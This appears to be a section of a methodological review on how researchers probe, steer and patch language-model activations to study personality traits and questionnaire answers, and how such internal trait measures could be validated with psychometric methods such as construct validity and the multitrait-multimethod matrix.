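A successful probe along d shows that the students differ along the loneliness direction, so d · Δh isn't zero. Successful steering shows that the rating responds to that direction, so u · d isn't zero. The product of the two is the part of the difference in ratings that passes through the direction. Suppose adding one unit of d lowers the rating by 0.5 points, and the two students differ by 0.4 units. The direction then accounts for 0.2 points. If the ratings differ by 2 points, 90% of the difference doesn't pass through the direction, even though both the probe and the steering worked.

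### Steering with questionnaire directions

Hsu and colleagues ran a steering experiment, which they describe as exploratory. For each of the 16 subscales, they fitted a ridge regression to predict the 272 students' real scores from the model's activations for those students, and used the regression weights, scaled to length 1, as the steering direction. They added each direction to the last token's activation at seven strengths from −2 to 2. They then measured how much each direction changed the model's probability-weighted answers on every subscale per unit of strength, which gave a 16 × 16 matrix of steering effects.

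Some directions may raise every answer, and some items may shift easily whatever the direction. To remove these general effects, the researchers double-centred the matrix by subtracting each row's and each column's average and adding back the overall average. In one run with Llama 8B Instruct, the resulting matrix had a Mantel correlation of 0.28 with the human matrix (p = 0.009). A separate run used nine of the directions from artificial profiles, whose angles the researchers had compared earlier, and gave a correlation of 0.14, which wasn't significant (p = 0.216).

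The significant result may partly reflect how the researchers fitted the directions. Suppose the model's life-satisfaction answers depend only on a life-satisfaction direction and not on loneliness. Because lonely students tend to be less satisfied, a regression trained on the students' scores will produce a loneliness direction that points partly opposite to the life-satisfaction direction. Adding the loneliness direction will then lower the life-satisfaction answers, even though the link came from the students' scores and not from the network. The directions from artificial profiles don't have this problem. But they cover only nine subscales, which give 36 pairs instead of 120, so that test could easily miss a real effect, and the difference between 0.28 and 0.14 may be due to chance.

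The test also doesn't check the most basic prediction, that adding the loneliness direction should change loneliness answers more than other answers. Those effects are on the diagonal of the matrix, which a Mantel correlation leaves out.

Results for other models don't show a steady trend with model size. Several instruct models had positive correlations, and the strongest were in Llama 3B and Qwen 3B, whose trait directions had shown almost no human-like arrangement. Another run with Llama 8B Instruct gave a weaker result than the one above. One reason may be that the researchers used the same strengths in every model, so a given strength could be large relative to one model's activations and negligible relative to another's.

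Across the 14 models Hsu and colleagues tested, those whose trait directions better matched the human matrix tended to have steeper slopes in their answers (r = 0.68, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.87). This result barely changed after controlling for model size. The correlation was 0.90 among the seven instruct models but only 0.17 among the base models. Better training could improve both measures without one causing the other. Qwen 14B Base amplifies correlations even though its trait directions barely match the human matrix.

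### Opposite reactions to the same situation

In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su used single sparse autoencoder features to steer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its reasoning model R1. A language model wrote 500 pairs of sentences for each Big Five trait, each pair describing a high-trait and a low-trait reaction to the same situation. For example, an agreeable person offers warm support after a friend's break-up, while a disagreeable one focuses on practical realities.

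Matching the situations removes many differences unrelated to the trait. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) instead contrasts prompts that tell the model what to be, such as an outgoing, energetic individual or a reserved, introspective one. A feature that distinguishes those prompts may respond to the instruction more than to the behaviour.

Zhang and colleagues kept features that were active for at least 80 more sentences at one end of the trait than at the other, and for at least 20% of the sentences at one end. They then added each feature's direction to the residual stream at several strengths, up to the feature's highest recorded activation. They used a language model to judge whether the answers to six open questions changed in line with the trait, and psychologists checked its decisions.

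This second step was necessary because a feature could detect conscientious behaviour well but have almost no influence on whether the model described it. One feature in layer 23 was active for 88% of the conscientious reactions and 10% of the opposite ones, but steering with it hardly changed the text. At every steering strength, the model wrote that it would remain calm and focused.

The researchers also had the sentences rewritten with different words and grammar. All five selected features still passed the threshold, though some by a smaller margin. The neuroticism feature's lead fell from 274 sentences to 151, and the openness feature's from 132 to 95, not far above the required 80. The conscientiousness feature's lead rose slightly, from 316 to 329. Its strongest activations were mostly on full stops, but sentences at both ends of the trait contain them, so punctuation alone can't explain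 the lead. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the feature responds to the meaning of the whole preceding clause, which is plausible because a full stop is the first point where the clause is complete.

### Effects on advice

TRAIT is a benchmark in which a user describes a situation and the model chooses between pieces of advice that reflect high or low levels of a trait. Zhang and colleagues had the model explain its reasoning before it chose, and discarded incoherent or unusable answers. The table gives the proportion of valid answers that were high-trait choices. The dense direction is an ordinary trait direction, as in the persona-vector method. The prompt describes a personality in words.

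| Trait | No intervention | Sparse feature, up / down | Dense direction, up / down | Prompt, high / low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.705 | 0.785 / 0.628 | 0.807 / 0.422 | 0.758 / 0.610 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.870 | 0.904 / 0.829 | 0.715 / 0.763 | 0.861 / 0.822 |
| Extraversion | 0.446 | 0.661 / 0.397 | 0.295 / 0.143 | 0.572 / 0.215 |
| Neuroticism | 0.212 | 0.441 / 0.102 | 0.929 / 0.127 | 0.221 / 0.126 |
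| Openness | 0.521 | 0.544 / 0.516 | 0.614 / 0.352 | 0.616 / 0.403 |

Adjusting the extraversion and neuroticism features clearly changed the advice. Raising the neuroticism feature doubled the share of neurotic choices, and lowering it halved that share. For every trait, at least 94% of the answers remained valid.

Openness shifted 2.2 percentage points up and 0.5 down. If the benchmark had 1,000 situations per trait, sampling error would make a proportion near one half vary by about 1.6 points, so at least the downward shift is not evidence of control. The dense direction and the prompt both moved openness much further.

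Dense steering had a high score for neuroticism (0.929), but only 14% of the model's answers were valid when the researchers added the direction, and 28% when they subtracted it. In one case, the model repeated more than 20 times that it felt stuck. But for agreeableness, the dense direction had a larger range than the sparse feature and kept about 99% of answers valid. The researchers took the steering strength for the dense directions from an earlier study, so weaker steering might have prevented the invalid answers for neuroticism. The comparison is better evidence that steering too strongly is harmful than that sparse features are generally better.

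The rule for selecting features was also lenient, since a feature qualified if steering it worked on just one of the six questions. If a judge wrongly accepted an unrelated change 5% of the time, a feature unrelated to the trait would have a 26% chance of qualifying. Each question also covers a different facet of the trait, so a feature that affected only warmth could qualify as an extraversion feature. In a check on 723 candidates, the language-model judge accepted 286 and a panel of psychologists accepted 138. Only 103 were on both lists, so the psychologists rejected nearly two thirds of the features that the judge had accepted. The TRAIT results partly make up for this, because they come from separate situations. They support the extraversion and neuroticism features well and the openness feature hardly at all.

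### Are the side effects human-like?

Zhang and colleagues then applied the same features while the model took SocialEval, a test of interpersonal abilities such as teamwork and anger management. Each feature improved some scores and lowered others, which they interpret as consistent with research on human personality. Some results fit that research. Raising conscientiousness increased accuracy on responsibility management from 57% to 62%, and lowering it reduced accuracy to 45%. Raising extraversion improved expressive skill and worsened detail management.

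Other results fit poorly. Raising the neuroticism feature increased the "capacity for social warmth" from 50% to 56%, while raising the agreeableness feature increased it only to 50.6%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that neuroticism makes the model more emotionally expressive. But if they could also explain a loss of warmth, the gain is weak confirmation. They also call creative skill the most notable improvement from openness, but it stayed at 63.3% when they raised the openness feature.

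Some of the changes may involve very few questions. Artistic skill rose from 61.54% to 76.92% when the researchers raised extraversion. These figures equal 8/13 and 10/13, so the difference could be two answers. Four of the abilities also have identical scores for extraversion and neuroticism, to four decimal places, at all three settings. Two features in different layers are unlikely to produce this by chance, so the tables may contain a copying error.

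A more convincing test would use human studies to predict, before running the model, whether each ability will improve or decline, and then count the correct predictions. Repeating the test with random features of the same strength would show how often a pattern of gains and losses looks psychologically meaningful by chance.

The TRAIT results show that changing certain features changes the model's advice. But these features describe the model's own expressed behaviour, not a student whose answers are in the prompt. The researchers also pushed these features towards their highest recorded activations, which may rarely occur when the model gives ordinary advice. To test whether the model normally relies on the neuroticism feature, they could remove only its natural activation and check whether the model still gives anxious and calm users different advice.

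### Patching personas and identity cues

Two studies used patching to follow information about a person through the network. Both concern identities, not questionnaire scores.

Poonia and Jain had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answer about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, as a "good student", "bad student", "Asian student" and so on. For ten pairs of identities, they selected the questions that the model got right with one identity and wrong with the other. They then copied activations from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. They mainly measured how much the correct option gained relative to the average of all four options.

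Copying the output of MLP layers 1 to 3 or attention layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects in all ten pairs. In the first MLP layer, copying the activation at the identity word alone worked almost as well as copying it at every token, but this stopped working in later layers. The early MLP layers affected the output only through later layers, which fits Poonia and Jain's proposal that early MLP layers hand over to attention heads. They identified eight heads whose activations raised the correct option's score and four that lowered it, and several of these attended especially strongly to racial identities.

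However, the effect traced by patching is very small. Personas with negative attributes gave the correct answer a probability only 0.0027 lower than those with positive ones. The "good student" was right and the "bad student" wrong on 272 questions, while the reverse happened on 245. Patching used between 71 and 300 questions per pair, at most about 2% of the test, and the model was probably close to undecided on many of them. The result shows how one word can change a close decision, but it may not extend to cases where the model has to combine 20 answers.

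Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied cues that are closer to a questionnaire, because the model has to infer the identity. They wrote conversations that hinted at a user's race, gender or age, for example through holidays or slang, and matched each with a neutral conversation on the same topics. Five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters then recommended films. At each layer, the researchers copied the last token's activation from the cued run into the neutral one and measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved towards the cued run:

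$$\text{share recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance between patched and cued}}{\text{distance between neutral and cued}}$$

They used this measure mainly to rank layers, and didn't separate MLP layers from attention heads. In the ten highest-ranked layers, the size of the difference between cued and neutral activations correlated with the change in recommendations across conversations, with correlations as high as 0.87. For cues that hardly affected the recommendations, the correlations were mostly weak.

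Copying a whole activation in a late layer may recover most of the difference only because the model has already computed its answer. After the final layer, the last token's activation fully determines the next-token probabilities, so copying it recovers 100% of the difference regardless of what the model has inferred about the user.

Yan and colleagues also removed the average direction for a cue, using

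$$h' = h - \alpha\,(v \cdot h)\,v$$

where v has length 1. At α = 1, this removes exactly the part of the activation along v. At α = 5, it replaces that part with −4 times its original value, which is closer to strong steering in the opposite direction. In conversations with race and age cues, Qwen3-8B's share of race-associated films fell by 0.059 at α = 1 and by 0.128 at α = 5. A random change of the same size as the exact removal raised it by 0.009. This is good evidence that the direction normally contributes to the recommendations. For gender cues in Mistral 7B, the fall was 0.169 at α = 5 but only 0.009 at α = 1, so that larger number says little about what the model normally does.

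Even the Qwen result doesn't show that the model infers the user's race. The cues are also about particular topics, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might just continue those topics in its recommendations. The same explanation could account for the results on the questionnaire task.

### A patching test for the questionnaire task

The cross-persona task is well suited to patching. For example, the donor can be a lonely student and the recipient a contented one. Their prompts contain the same 20 loneliness items and differ only in the answer digits, so every token in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. In both prompts, a fixed instruction to respond as this person comes between the answers and the target item.

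The tokens of that instruction are a good place to intervene. A transformer processes each token using only the ones before it, so these activations can't contain the coming digit or anything else about the target item. They may contain a summary of the student. Researchers could estimate a loneliness direction d at these tokens from other students, then give the recipient the donor's value along that direction only:

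$$h' = h_{\text{recipient}} + (d \cdot h_{\text{donor}} - d \cdot h_{\text{recipient}})\,d$$

The contented student's 20 answers stay in the prompt. If the model uses a loneliness estimate stored there to answer, its life-satisfaction ratings should fall. Peace of mind would be a useful second target because two of its seven items are reverse-worded. Ratings on those two should rise while the other five fall, whereas a general shift towards low numbers would lower all seven.

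Answers to factual questions shouldn't change, and neither should ratings on any subscale where the model already rates the two students the same. We should judge this by the model's own behaviour rather than by the human correlations, because models exaggerate some relations and invent others.

*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) measures the size of the effect by dividing the change in the model's rating after a swap by the full difference between the donor's and recipient's ratings. Suppose the model rates life satisfaction at 5.0 for the contented student (the recipient), 3.0 for the lonely one (the donor) and 4.2 after the swap. The swap then produces (4.2 − 5.0)/(3.0 − 5.0), or 40%, of the difference. This share should be similar for all five life-satisfaction items if a single loneliness estimate is responsible, but could differ from item to item if separate links between items are.

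Several comparisons would make the result easier to interpret:

| What the contented student's run receives | If answers pass through the loneliness direction | If they bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own activation | No change | No change |
| Loneliness value of another contented student | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Loneliness value of a lonely student | Life satisfaction falls | Almost no change |
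| Equally large change along a random direction | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Everything from the lonely student except the loneliness value | Almost no change | Life satisfaction may fall |

Copying a run's own activation back into that run checks the code, and in *The Elephant in the Question* this reproduced every result exactly. Using donors who are as contented as the recipient shows how much an activation from any other run disturbs the model. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes a design that pairs both high- and low-confidence donors with both high- and low-confidence recipients, and uses the same recipients in the matched and mismatched conditions. The questionnaire test should also run in both directions, testing whether a contented donor raises a lonely student's ratings.

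The last row of the table guards against a less obvious error, in which a badly estimated direction makes the model appear to use a trait it ignores. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the rating depends only on the second. The first number is 2 for the lonely student and 0 for the contented one, and the second is 0 for both. A badly estimated loneliness direction might point equally along both numbers. Swapping the value along this direction changes the contented student's activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which changes the rating. Swapping everything else instead changes the activation to (1, −1), which has the opposite effect. When the two swaps produce large effects that cancel, the direction is an artefact.

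Tests should check whether a swap produces the donor's answer, not just whether it changes the original one. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), swaps at one early position moved the model away from its original answer 97.5% of the time and produced the donor's answer 80.1% of the time, so some swaps disrupted the computation without transferring the result. Effects would also be more informative in rating points than in standardized units, because a tiny shift that is the same for everyone can have a very large standardized effect, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė point out about swapping details in a profile.

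Even a clear result would leave open whether the direction represents loneliness or something broader, such as how bad the student's life seems. To help distinguish these, researchers could use Big Five prompts for two students who differ in extraversion but score similarly on the other four traits, or change only one student's two extraversion answers. Swapping the value along the extraversion direction should then reproduce most of the difference in positive affect, while swapping the neuroticism value should have almost no effect. If both swaps worked equally well, the directions would probably share a general evaluation of the person.

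A failed swap would be harder to interpret, because the model's attention heads can still read the contented student's original answers at the target item and rebuild the estimate. Similarly, changing one layer's neurons barely affected the labels in Harada and Hamada's study. Researchers could also swap the value at every later token and layer, but they would then need the reverse-worded items to rule out the possibility that the swap simply makes certain digits more likely. They should repeat the test with many pairs of students and more than one measure, since patching results depend on such choices, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes.

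*Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide, recommends activation patching for research of this kind. But as of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an activation patching test for predicting one questionnaire from another. Hsu and colleagues state that their steering didn't test mediation. Their repository contains the code and the students' anonymized answers, so the experiment wouldn't require new human data.

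## How can an internal trait measure be validated against test scores?

A patching test could show that life-satisfaction ratings depend on a direction researchers labeled "loneliness" without showing that the label is correct. Psychologists face the same problem with questionnaires because nobody can observe loneliness directly to check a score against it. The methods they developed for this in the 1950s apply to activations with few changes.

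### Construct validity

An employer who wants a test to predict job performance can correlate its scores with later performance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which no available criterion fully defines the quality, or construct, of interest. The researcher then has to place the construct in a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect it with other constructs and with what can be observed. The more of the network's predictions the scores fulfil, the stronger the case that the test measures the construct.

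In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores are unrelated to students' career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation. A loneliness direction needs the same kind of check against rival labels, such as low mood.

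Cronbach and Meehl also wanted researchers to estimate how valid a measure is instead of just declaring it valid. If a supposed creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and the theory treats the two as independent, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. A loneliness direction could be compared in the same way with the average raw digit in the prompt. Nine of the 20 items are reverse-worded, so this average carries little information about loneliness, and a strong correlation with it would suggest that the direction partly tracks the digits themselves.

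A measure can also replace the standard it was first checked against. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. But thermometers gave more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points for the same material, and eventually replaced touch as the standard. An internal measure could replace a questionnaire in the same way, but it would have to predict other things better, such as how a student's friends describe them, and not just disagree with the questionnaire.

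### Separating traits from methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. Part of a loneliness score reflects loneliness, and part reflects how the person goes about rating statements from 1 to 4. To separate the two, researchers need at least two traits and two methods. In this invented example, each student has a position along two trait directions and a score on two questionnaires, and the values in brackets are reliabilities:

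| | Loneliness direction | Extraversion direction | Loneliness questionnaire | Extraversion questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness direction | (0.80) | | | |
| Extraversion direction | −0.75 | (0.80) | | |
| Loneliness questionnaire | 0.45 | −0.40 | (0.90) | |
| Extraversion questionnaire | −0.42 | 0.38 | −0.30 | (0.75) |

The two measures of loneliness correlate at 0.45 and the two measures of extraversion at 0.38. This agreement is called convergent validity. Discriminant validity requires these correlations to be stronger, ignoring signs, than those between different traits. The extraversion direction fails this test because it correlates more strongly with loneliness scores (−0.40) than with extraversion scores (0.38). The two directions correlate with each other at −0.75, while the questionnaires correlate at only −0.30. Both directions may mostly measure how well the student's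 life seems to be going.

Campbell and Fiske also require that relations between traits form the same pattern under every method. The example meets this requirement, as far as two traits can show, because loneliness and extraversion correlate negatively throughout. A Mantel correlation tests essentially this requirement and none of the others, so the high values in earlier sections could occur even if the directions barely distinguish one trait from another.

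Human tests often fail too. Campbell and Fiske re-examined data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their peers' courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. The four ratings correlated at 0.63 to 0.78 with one another, but only at 0.10 to 0.16 with word-association measures of the same traits. The Taiwanese data can't reveal this problem because they measure each of the 16 constructs only once, by self-report. Some of the human correlations may come from shared habits of answering, and a model could match the matrix partly by reproducing those habits.

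The cross-persona task also makes it hard to tell a measure of life satisfaction from a measure of loneliness. In the earlier example, a straight-line prediction of life satisfaction from a loneliness score correlated at 0.5 with real life satisfaction but at −1 with loneliness. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, that prediction measures loneliness with the sign reversed. So does any life-satisfaction estimate that a model derives from loneliness answers alone, however sophisticated the inference. To validate an internal measure of life satisfaction, researchers have to give the model information that separates the two traits, such as several questionnaires or the student's own writing.

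### Reliability of directions and scores

A trait direction can be unreliable in two ways. Researchers might get a different direction from different data, or the same student's position along it might change when the prompt changes slightly. One problem can occur without the other. For example, even if a direction is precisely estimated, a student's position along it could still change a lot with punctuation.

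For the first problem, Hsu and colleagues computed each direction separately on two halves of the data and estimated the reliability of the full-data direction as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the agreement between the halves. They required a reliability of at least 0.3 for one steering experiment, which is lenient because an agreement of about 0.18 is enough to meet it. Geng and colleagues compared directions for the same trait computed from different pairs of fictional characters. The median similarity was 0.595, compared with 0.003 for directions of different traits. By the formula for combining parallel items, averaging the directions from five such pairs should give a reliability of about 0.88.

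These comparisons use mostly the same method, because every pair of characters shares the trait word in the prompt and the set of scenarios. Campbell and Fiske describe a continuum from reliability, which is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a trait, to validity, which is agreement between very different ones. Agreement between a direction from character role-play and one from real people's diaries would be much closer to the validity end.

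A consistent direction can also be too narrow. *Text Psychometrics* defines content validity as how fully a test captures the range of expressions of a construct. A loneliness direction built from answers about weekends might detect that someone spends Saturdays alone but miss a person who feels lonely in company.

### Three yardsticks

Researchers can compare an internal measure with at least three things, and agreement means something different for each:

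| Yardstick | Example for loneliness | What agreement suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The person's real scores | The student's score on a loneliness questionnaire that isn't in the prompt | The measure is accurate about the student |
| The model's questionnaire answers | The ratings the model gives when it answers as the student | The measure tracks the model's output in this format |
| The model's behaviour in open tasks | Whether the character accepts an invitation in a story the model writes | The measure predicts output beyond questionnaires |

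A model may infer a student's traits incorrectly and use that inference consistently in its output. A good internal measure of the inference would then match the model's answers and stories but not the student's real scores. An internal measure can also match the real scores but not the model's answers, if the model's activations contain accurate information about the student that its answers don't reflect.

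Real scores are also an imperfect standard. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular questionnaires is unknown, because few researchers have tested it the way Cronbach and Meehl recommended. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* warns against judging a new measure only by how well it predicts a self-report scale when that scale has known limitations. If a student underreports loneliness out of embarrassment, an internal measure that matches the questionnaire perfectly will underestimate it too.

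### Comparing whole models

Hsu and colleagues link internal measures to output mainly through the correlation of 0.68 already mentioned, which treats each model as a single case. The correlation is between how well a model's trait directions match the human matrix and how steep the slope of its answers is. It stayed between 0.58 and 0.74 when they left out any one model, and fell to 0.55 when they controlled for both size and instruction training.

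If the models were independent, the approximate 95% intervals would be 0.46 to 0.99 for the instruct models' correlation of 0.90 and −0.67 to 0.82 for the base models' correlation of 0.17. The difference between the two correlations isn't significant (p = 0.064). The base models' correlation could also be low because none of their Mantel correlations exceeds 0.14, which leaves hardly any variation in geometry for the slopes to correlate with.

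The models aren't independent, though, because they come from two families and each base model shares its entire pretraining with its instruct version. A psychologist would have a similar problem validating a questionnaire on 14 people from two families.

In a second comparison, across the nine models with probes, the adjusted probe slope correlated at 0.88 with the slope of the models' answers. Hsu and colleagues had made the adjustment by subtracting the inflation they estimated with artificial data. The unadjusted slope had a slightly higher correlation, 0.91. But the logarithm of the parameter count, based on nominal model sizes, correlates with the slope of the answers at 0.89 in the same nine models. Controlling for size still leaves a correlation of about 0.8 for the adjusted slope, so size may not explain the whole association, but nine related models are too few to tell.

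Qwen 14B Base matters more than its weight in these correlations suggests, because it has a slope of 1.28 with a Mantel correlation of only 0.13. That shouldn't happen if amplification requires trait directions to be arranged as they are in people. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when an expected correlation doesn't appear, either measure or the theory may be wrong. Here the directions may be poor estimates, since base models often don't stay in character when they write. Or amplification may not require that arrangement, as the arithmetic of expected answers implies. In both cases, a low Mantel correlation is a poor predictor of how a model will answer a questionnaire.

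### Reading characters from their dialogue

Geng and colleagues tested their directions on text that the model hadn't written. They took lines from Wikiquote for 256 fictional characters who each had at least 300 words of dialogue and hadn't been used to build the 385 directions. They ran each character's lines through Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, averaged the activations at layer 20, and correlated this average with every trait direction. This gave each character a profile of 385 values, which could be compared with the profile from human ratings.

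The correlation between the two profiles had a median of 0.33 and was positive for about 95% of the characters. For the 195 traits whose relations to other traits best matched the human pattern, the median was 0.40, and the correlation exceeded 0.5 for 35% of characters. For Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*, it was 0.77. Noise in the human ratings probably can't explain why the typical correlation is so much lower, because ratings of a trait from two random halves of the respondents correlated at 0.865 on average.

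Geng and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to characters whose lines give a misleading impression of their personality. The model scored Little John's blunt lines as cold and self-interested, while people rate him a warm companion. Aladdin's clever talk looked studious and disciplined, although raters see him as a spontaneous goof-off. The lawyer Denny Crane sounds focused and precise, but viewers know him as absent-minded and in decline. The raters had seen what these characters do, whereas the model had only their lines. A lonely student who writes cheerful messages would pose the same problem.

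The model's failures are evidence against the possibility that it just recognizes famous lines and recalls the character's reputation. If it did, it should have got Aladdin right.

A more serious worry is that a profile can correlate with human ratings without distinguishing one character from another. Many protagonists are brave, clever and determined. If the model's profile were nearly the same for every character and resembled the average one, most correlations would still be positive, and the exceptions would be the characters who differ most from the average. Peng and colleagues raised the same objection to correlations across questions for a single person. Geng and colleagues' permutation test doesn't address it, because shuffling the traits scrambles the average profile too. They could instead compare each profile with the ratings of other characters, or correlate one trait at a time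 across all 256 characters. The second option would also provide the values for a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

### From a direction to a score

A position along a direction has no natural units. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proposes persona-vector neutrality interpolation, which turns the position into a score from 0 to 100. The paper uses it to measure a model's default character, not that of a person in the prompt.

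The model answers questions under three instructions: to show a trait, to avoid it, and to respond neutrally. GPT-4.1-mini scores the first two sets of answers, which gives a high anchor s₊ and a low anchor s₋. It doesn't score the neutral answers. Their score depends on where their average activation lies between the other two averages:

$$w = \frac{(\bar{h}_{\text{neutral}} - \bar{h}_{-}) \cdot v}{v \cdot v}, \qquad v = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}$$

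$$\text{score} = s_{-} + w\,(s_{+} - s_{-})$$

The weight w is 0 at the trait-avoiding end and 1 at the trait-showing end, and Ma and colleagues cut off values outside this range. For example, if the average activations were (0, 0) for avoiding the trait, (10, 0) for showing it and (6, 8) for neutral answers, w would be 60/100, or 0.6. With anchors of 20 and 90, the score would be 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 62.

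A neutral activation of (6, 0) would also give 62, because the result doesn't depend on how far the neutral answers lie off the line. Here that distance is 8 units, almost as far as the two ends are from each other. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral behaviour may not lie on this line. The method also assumes that the judge's scores rise evenly along it. Their theoretical analysis doesn't test this, because it assumes that trait scores respond almost linearly to small changes along the direction.

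### Why a stable score can be wrong

Ma and colleagues repeated each measurement with ten sets of reworded prompts. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for two traits and two instruct models. For the judged answers, GPT-4.1-mini scores the model's replies to open questions.

| | 50-item questionnaire | 120-item questionnaire | Judged answers | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion, Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 42.9 ± 2.5 |
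| Extraversion, Llama 3 8B | 57.5 ± 9.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 | 39.3 ± 4.4 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |
| Neuroticism, Qwen 2.5 7B | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 36.5 ± 0.8 |
| Neuroticism, Llama 3 8B | 42.5 ± 10.4 | 30.6 ± 8.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

Interpolation had the smallest standard deviation for all five traits in both models, though sometimes only narrowly (0.68 against 0.69 for Qwen's agreeableness). This stability is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that the scores are valid, since a method that gave every model a score of 50 would have a standard deviation of zero. Some of the stability may also come from the anchors. An explicit instruction to be outgoing or withdrawn tightly constrains the model's answers, so the answers and their scores should change little with the wording.

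Reliability depends on how large the differences between cases are relative to the noise. On neuroticism, the judged answers put the two models 16.7 points apart, or about 5.6 standard deviations. Interpolation puts them 4.4 points apart, which is also about 4.4 standard deviations. The judged answers are less stable, but they separate the models better on neuroticism and conscientiousness, while interpolation does better on the other three traits.

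The methods also give different results. One puts Llama's neuroticism at 12 and another at 32. Qwen is more extraverted than Llama according to the judged answers, but less extraverted according to interpolation and both questionnaires. Standard deviations can't show which results are correct, so researchers would need an outside criterion, such as how people rate the two models after ordinary conversations with them.

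*Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao et al., 2023) tested stability on a larger scale by giving GPT-3.5 a 44-item Big Five questionnaire in 2,500 variations of instructions, item wording, language, answer labels and answer order. The model's trait scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 among people. However, the human figures measure differences between people, so a fairer comparison would be how much one person's score changes when the questions are reworded. Huang and colleagues note that reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it. Results on stability over time are also mixed, and *Personality testing of large language models* (2024) reports limited stability.

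Cronbach and Meehl argued that whether stable scores count for or against a test depends on the theory of the construct. If a model's expressed anxiety changes with the conversation, an anxiety score that stays constant does not reflect that change. They considered it more informative to intervene between two measurements than simply to repeat the test. For example, researchers could train a model on anxious dialogue and check whether its neuroticism score rises while its conscientiousness score changes less.

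### Do personality tests work on models?

Validating an internal trait measure against a model's questionnaire answers assumes that the answers themselves measure something. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) make the most systematic case that they do. They gave Google's PaLM models two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, and 11 related tests. Each model answered under 1,250 prompts that combined 50 short personas with different instructions and answer formats, and each prompt served as one simulated respondent.

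In the largest instruction-trained model, with 540 billion parameters, the two measures of the same trait correlated at 0.90 on average. This was 0.51 above the average correlation between different traits, more than the 0.40 the researchers required. The two measures correlated at 0.05 in a base model with 62 billion parameters, compared with 0.87 in an instruction-trained model of the same size. The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), extends the work to 18 models and concludes that the measurements are reliable and valid for some models under specific prompts.

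Two Big Five questionnaires with rating scales are very similar methods, so by Campbell and Fiske's definition the 0.90 correlation is closer to reliability than to validity. The simulated respondents also kept the same prompt across tests, so a wording that makes a model agree with everything would affect both questionnaires and could make them look more consistent with each other. Better evidence of validity is that personalities set through the prompt also affected the social media posts the most capable model wrote.

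Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2025) also defend questionnaires in *Assessment and manipulation of latent constructs in pre-trained language models*. They reformulated questionnaires so that simpler models could answer them, and tested 88 models. Anxiety, depression and sense of coherence correlated with one another much as they do in people. This is again a match in the pattern of correlations, which Campbell and Fiske treat as only one of several requirements for validity.

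In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) found that models often agree with both an item and its opposite, such as being extraverted and being introverted. If a model answers 4 out of 5 to both, reverse scoring turns the second answer into a 2, and the average is 3. The model then looks moderately extraverted, although all it did was agree with both items. They also found that answers under different personas didn't separate into the five factors found in people.

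*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour. Instruction training made the answers more stable and the correlations between traits more human-like, but the answers didn't reliably predict behaviour in the tasks. Assigning a persona changed the answers as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on behaviour.

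These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Serapio-García and colleagues claim validity only for some models and prompts. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* suggests using questionnaires to describe how a model responds under specified prompts, without assuming that it has traits in the human sense. But Han and colleagues' results are a good reason not to accept an internal measure just because it matches questionnaire answers. If the answers don't predict behaviour, a direction that reproduces them may not either.

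The dispute is mainly about a model's own character or invented personas. When a model answers as a Taiwanese student, the student's real answers provide an independent standard. The tendency to agree can still distort the model's answers.

### When the same test defines and checks a direction

Validation is circular if researchers build and check a direction with the same instrument. This can happen with an AI judge as easily as with a questionnaire. Suppose a judge's extraversion scores depend equally on sociability and on the number of exclamation marks, and these two are unrelated. A direction that reproduced the judge's scores exactly would correlate at 1.00 with those scores, but at only 0.71 with sociability. Testing the direction on new answers with the same judge wouldn't reveal the problem.

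Ma and colleagues use GPT-4.1-mini to set both anchors and to score the answers used for comparison. They respond that the judge affects only the anchors, since the weight comes from activations, and that their main claim is about stability. This is a fair defence of the stability claim, but the meaning of the scores still depends on one judge.

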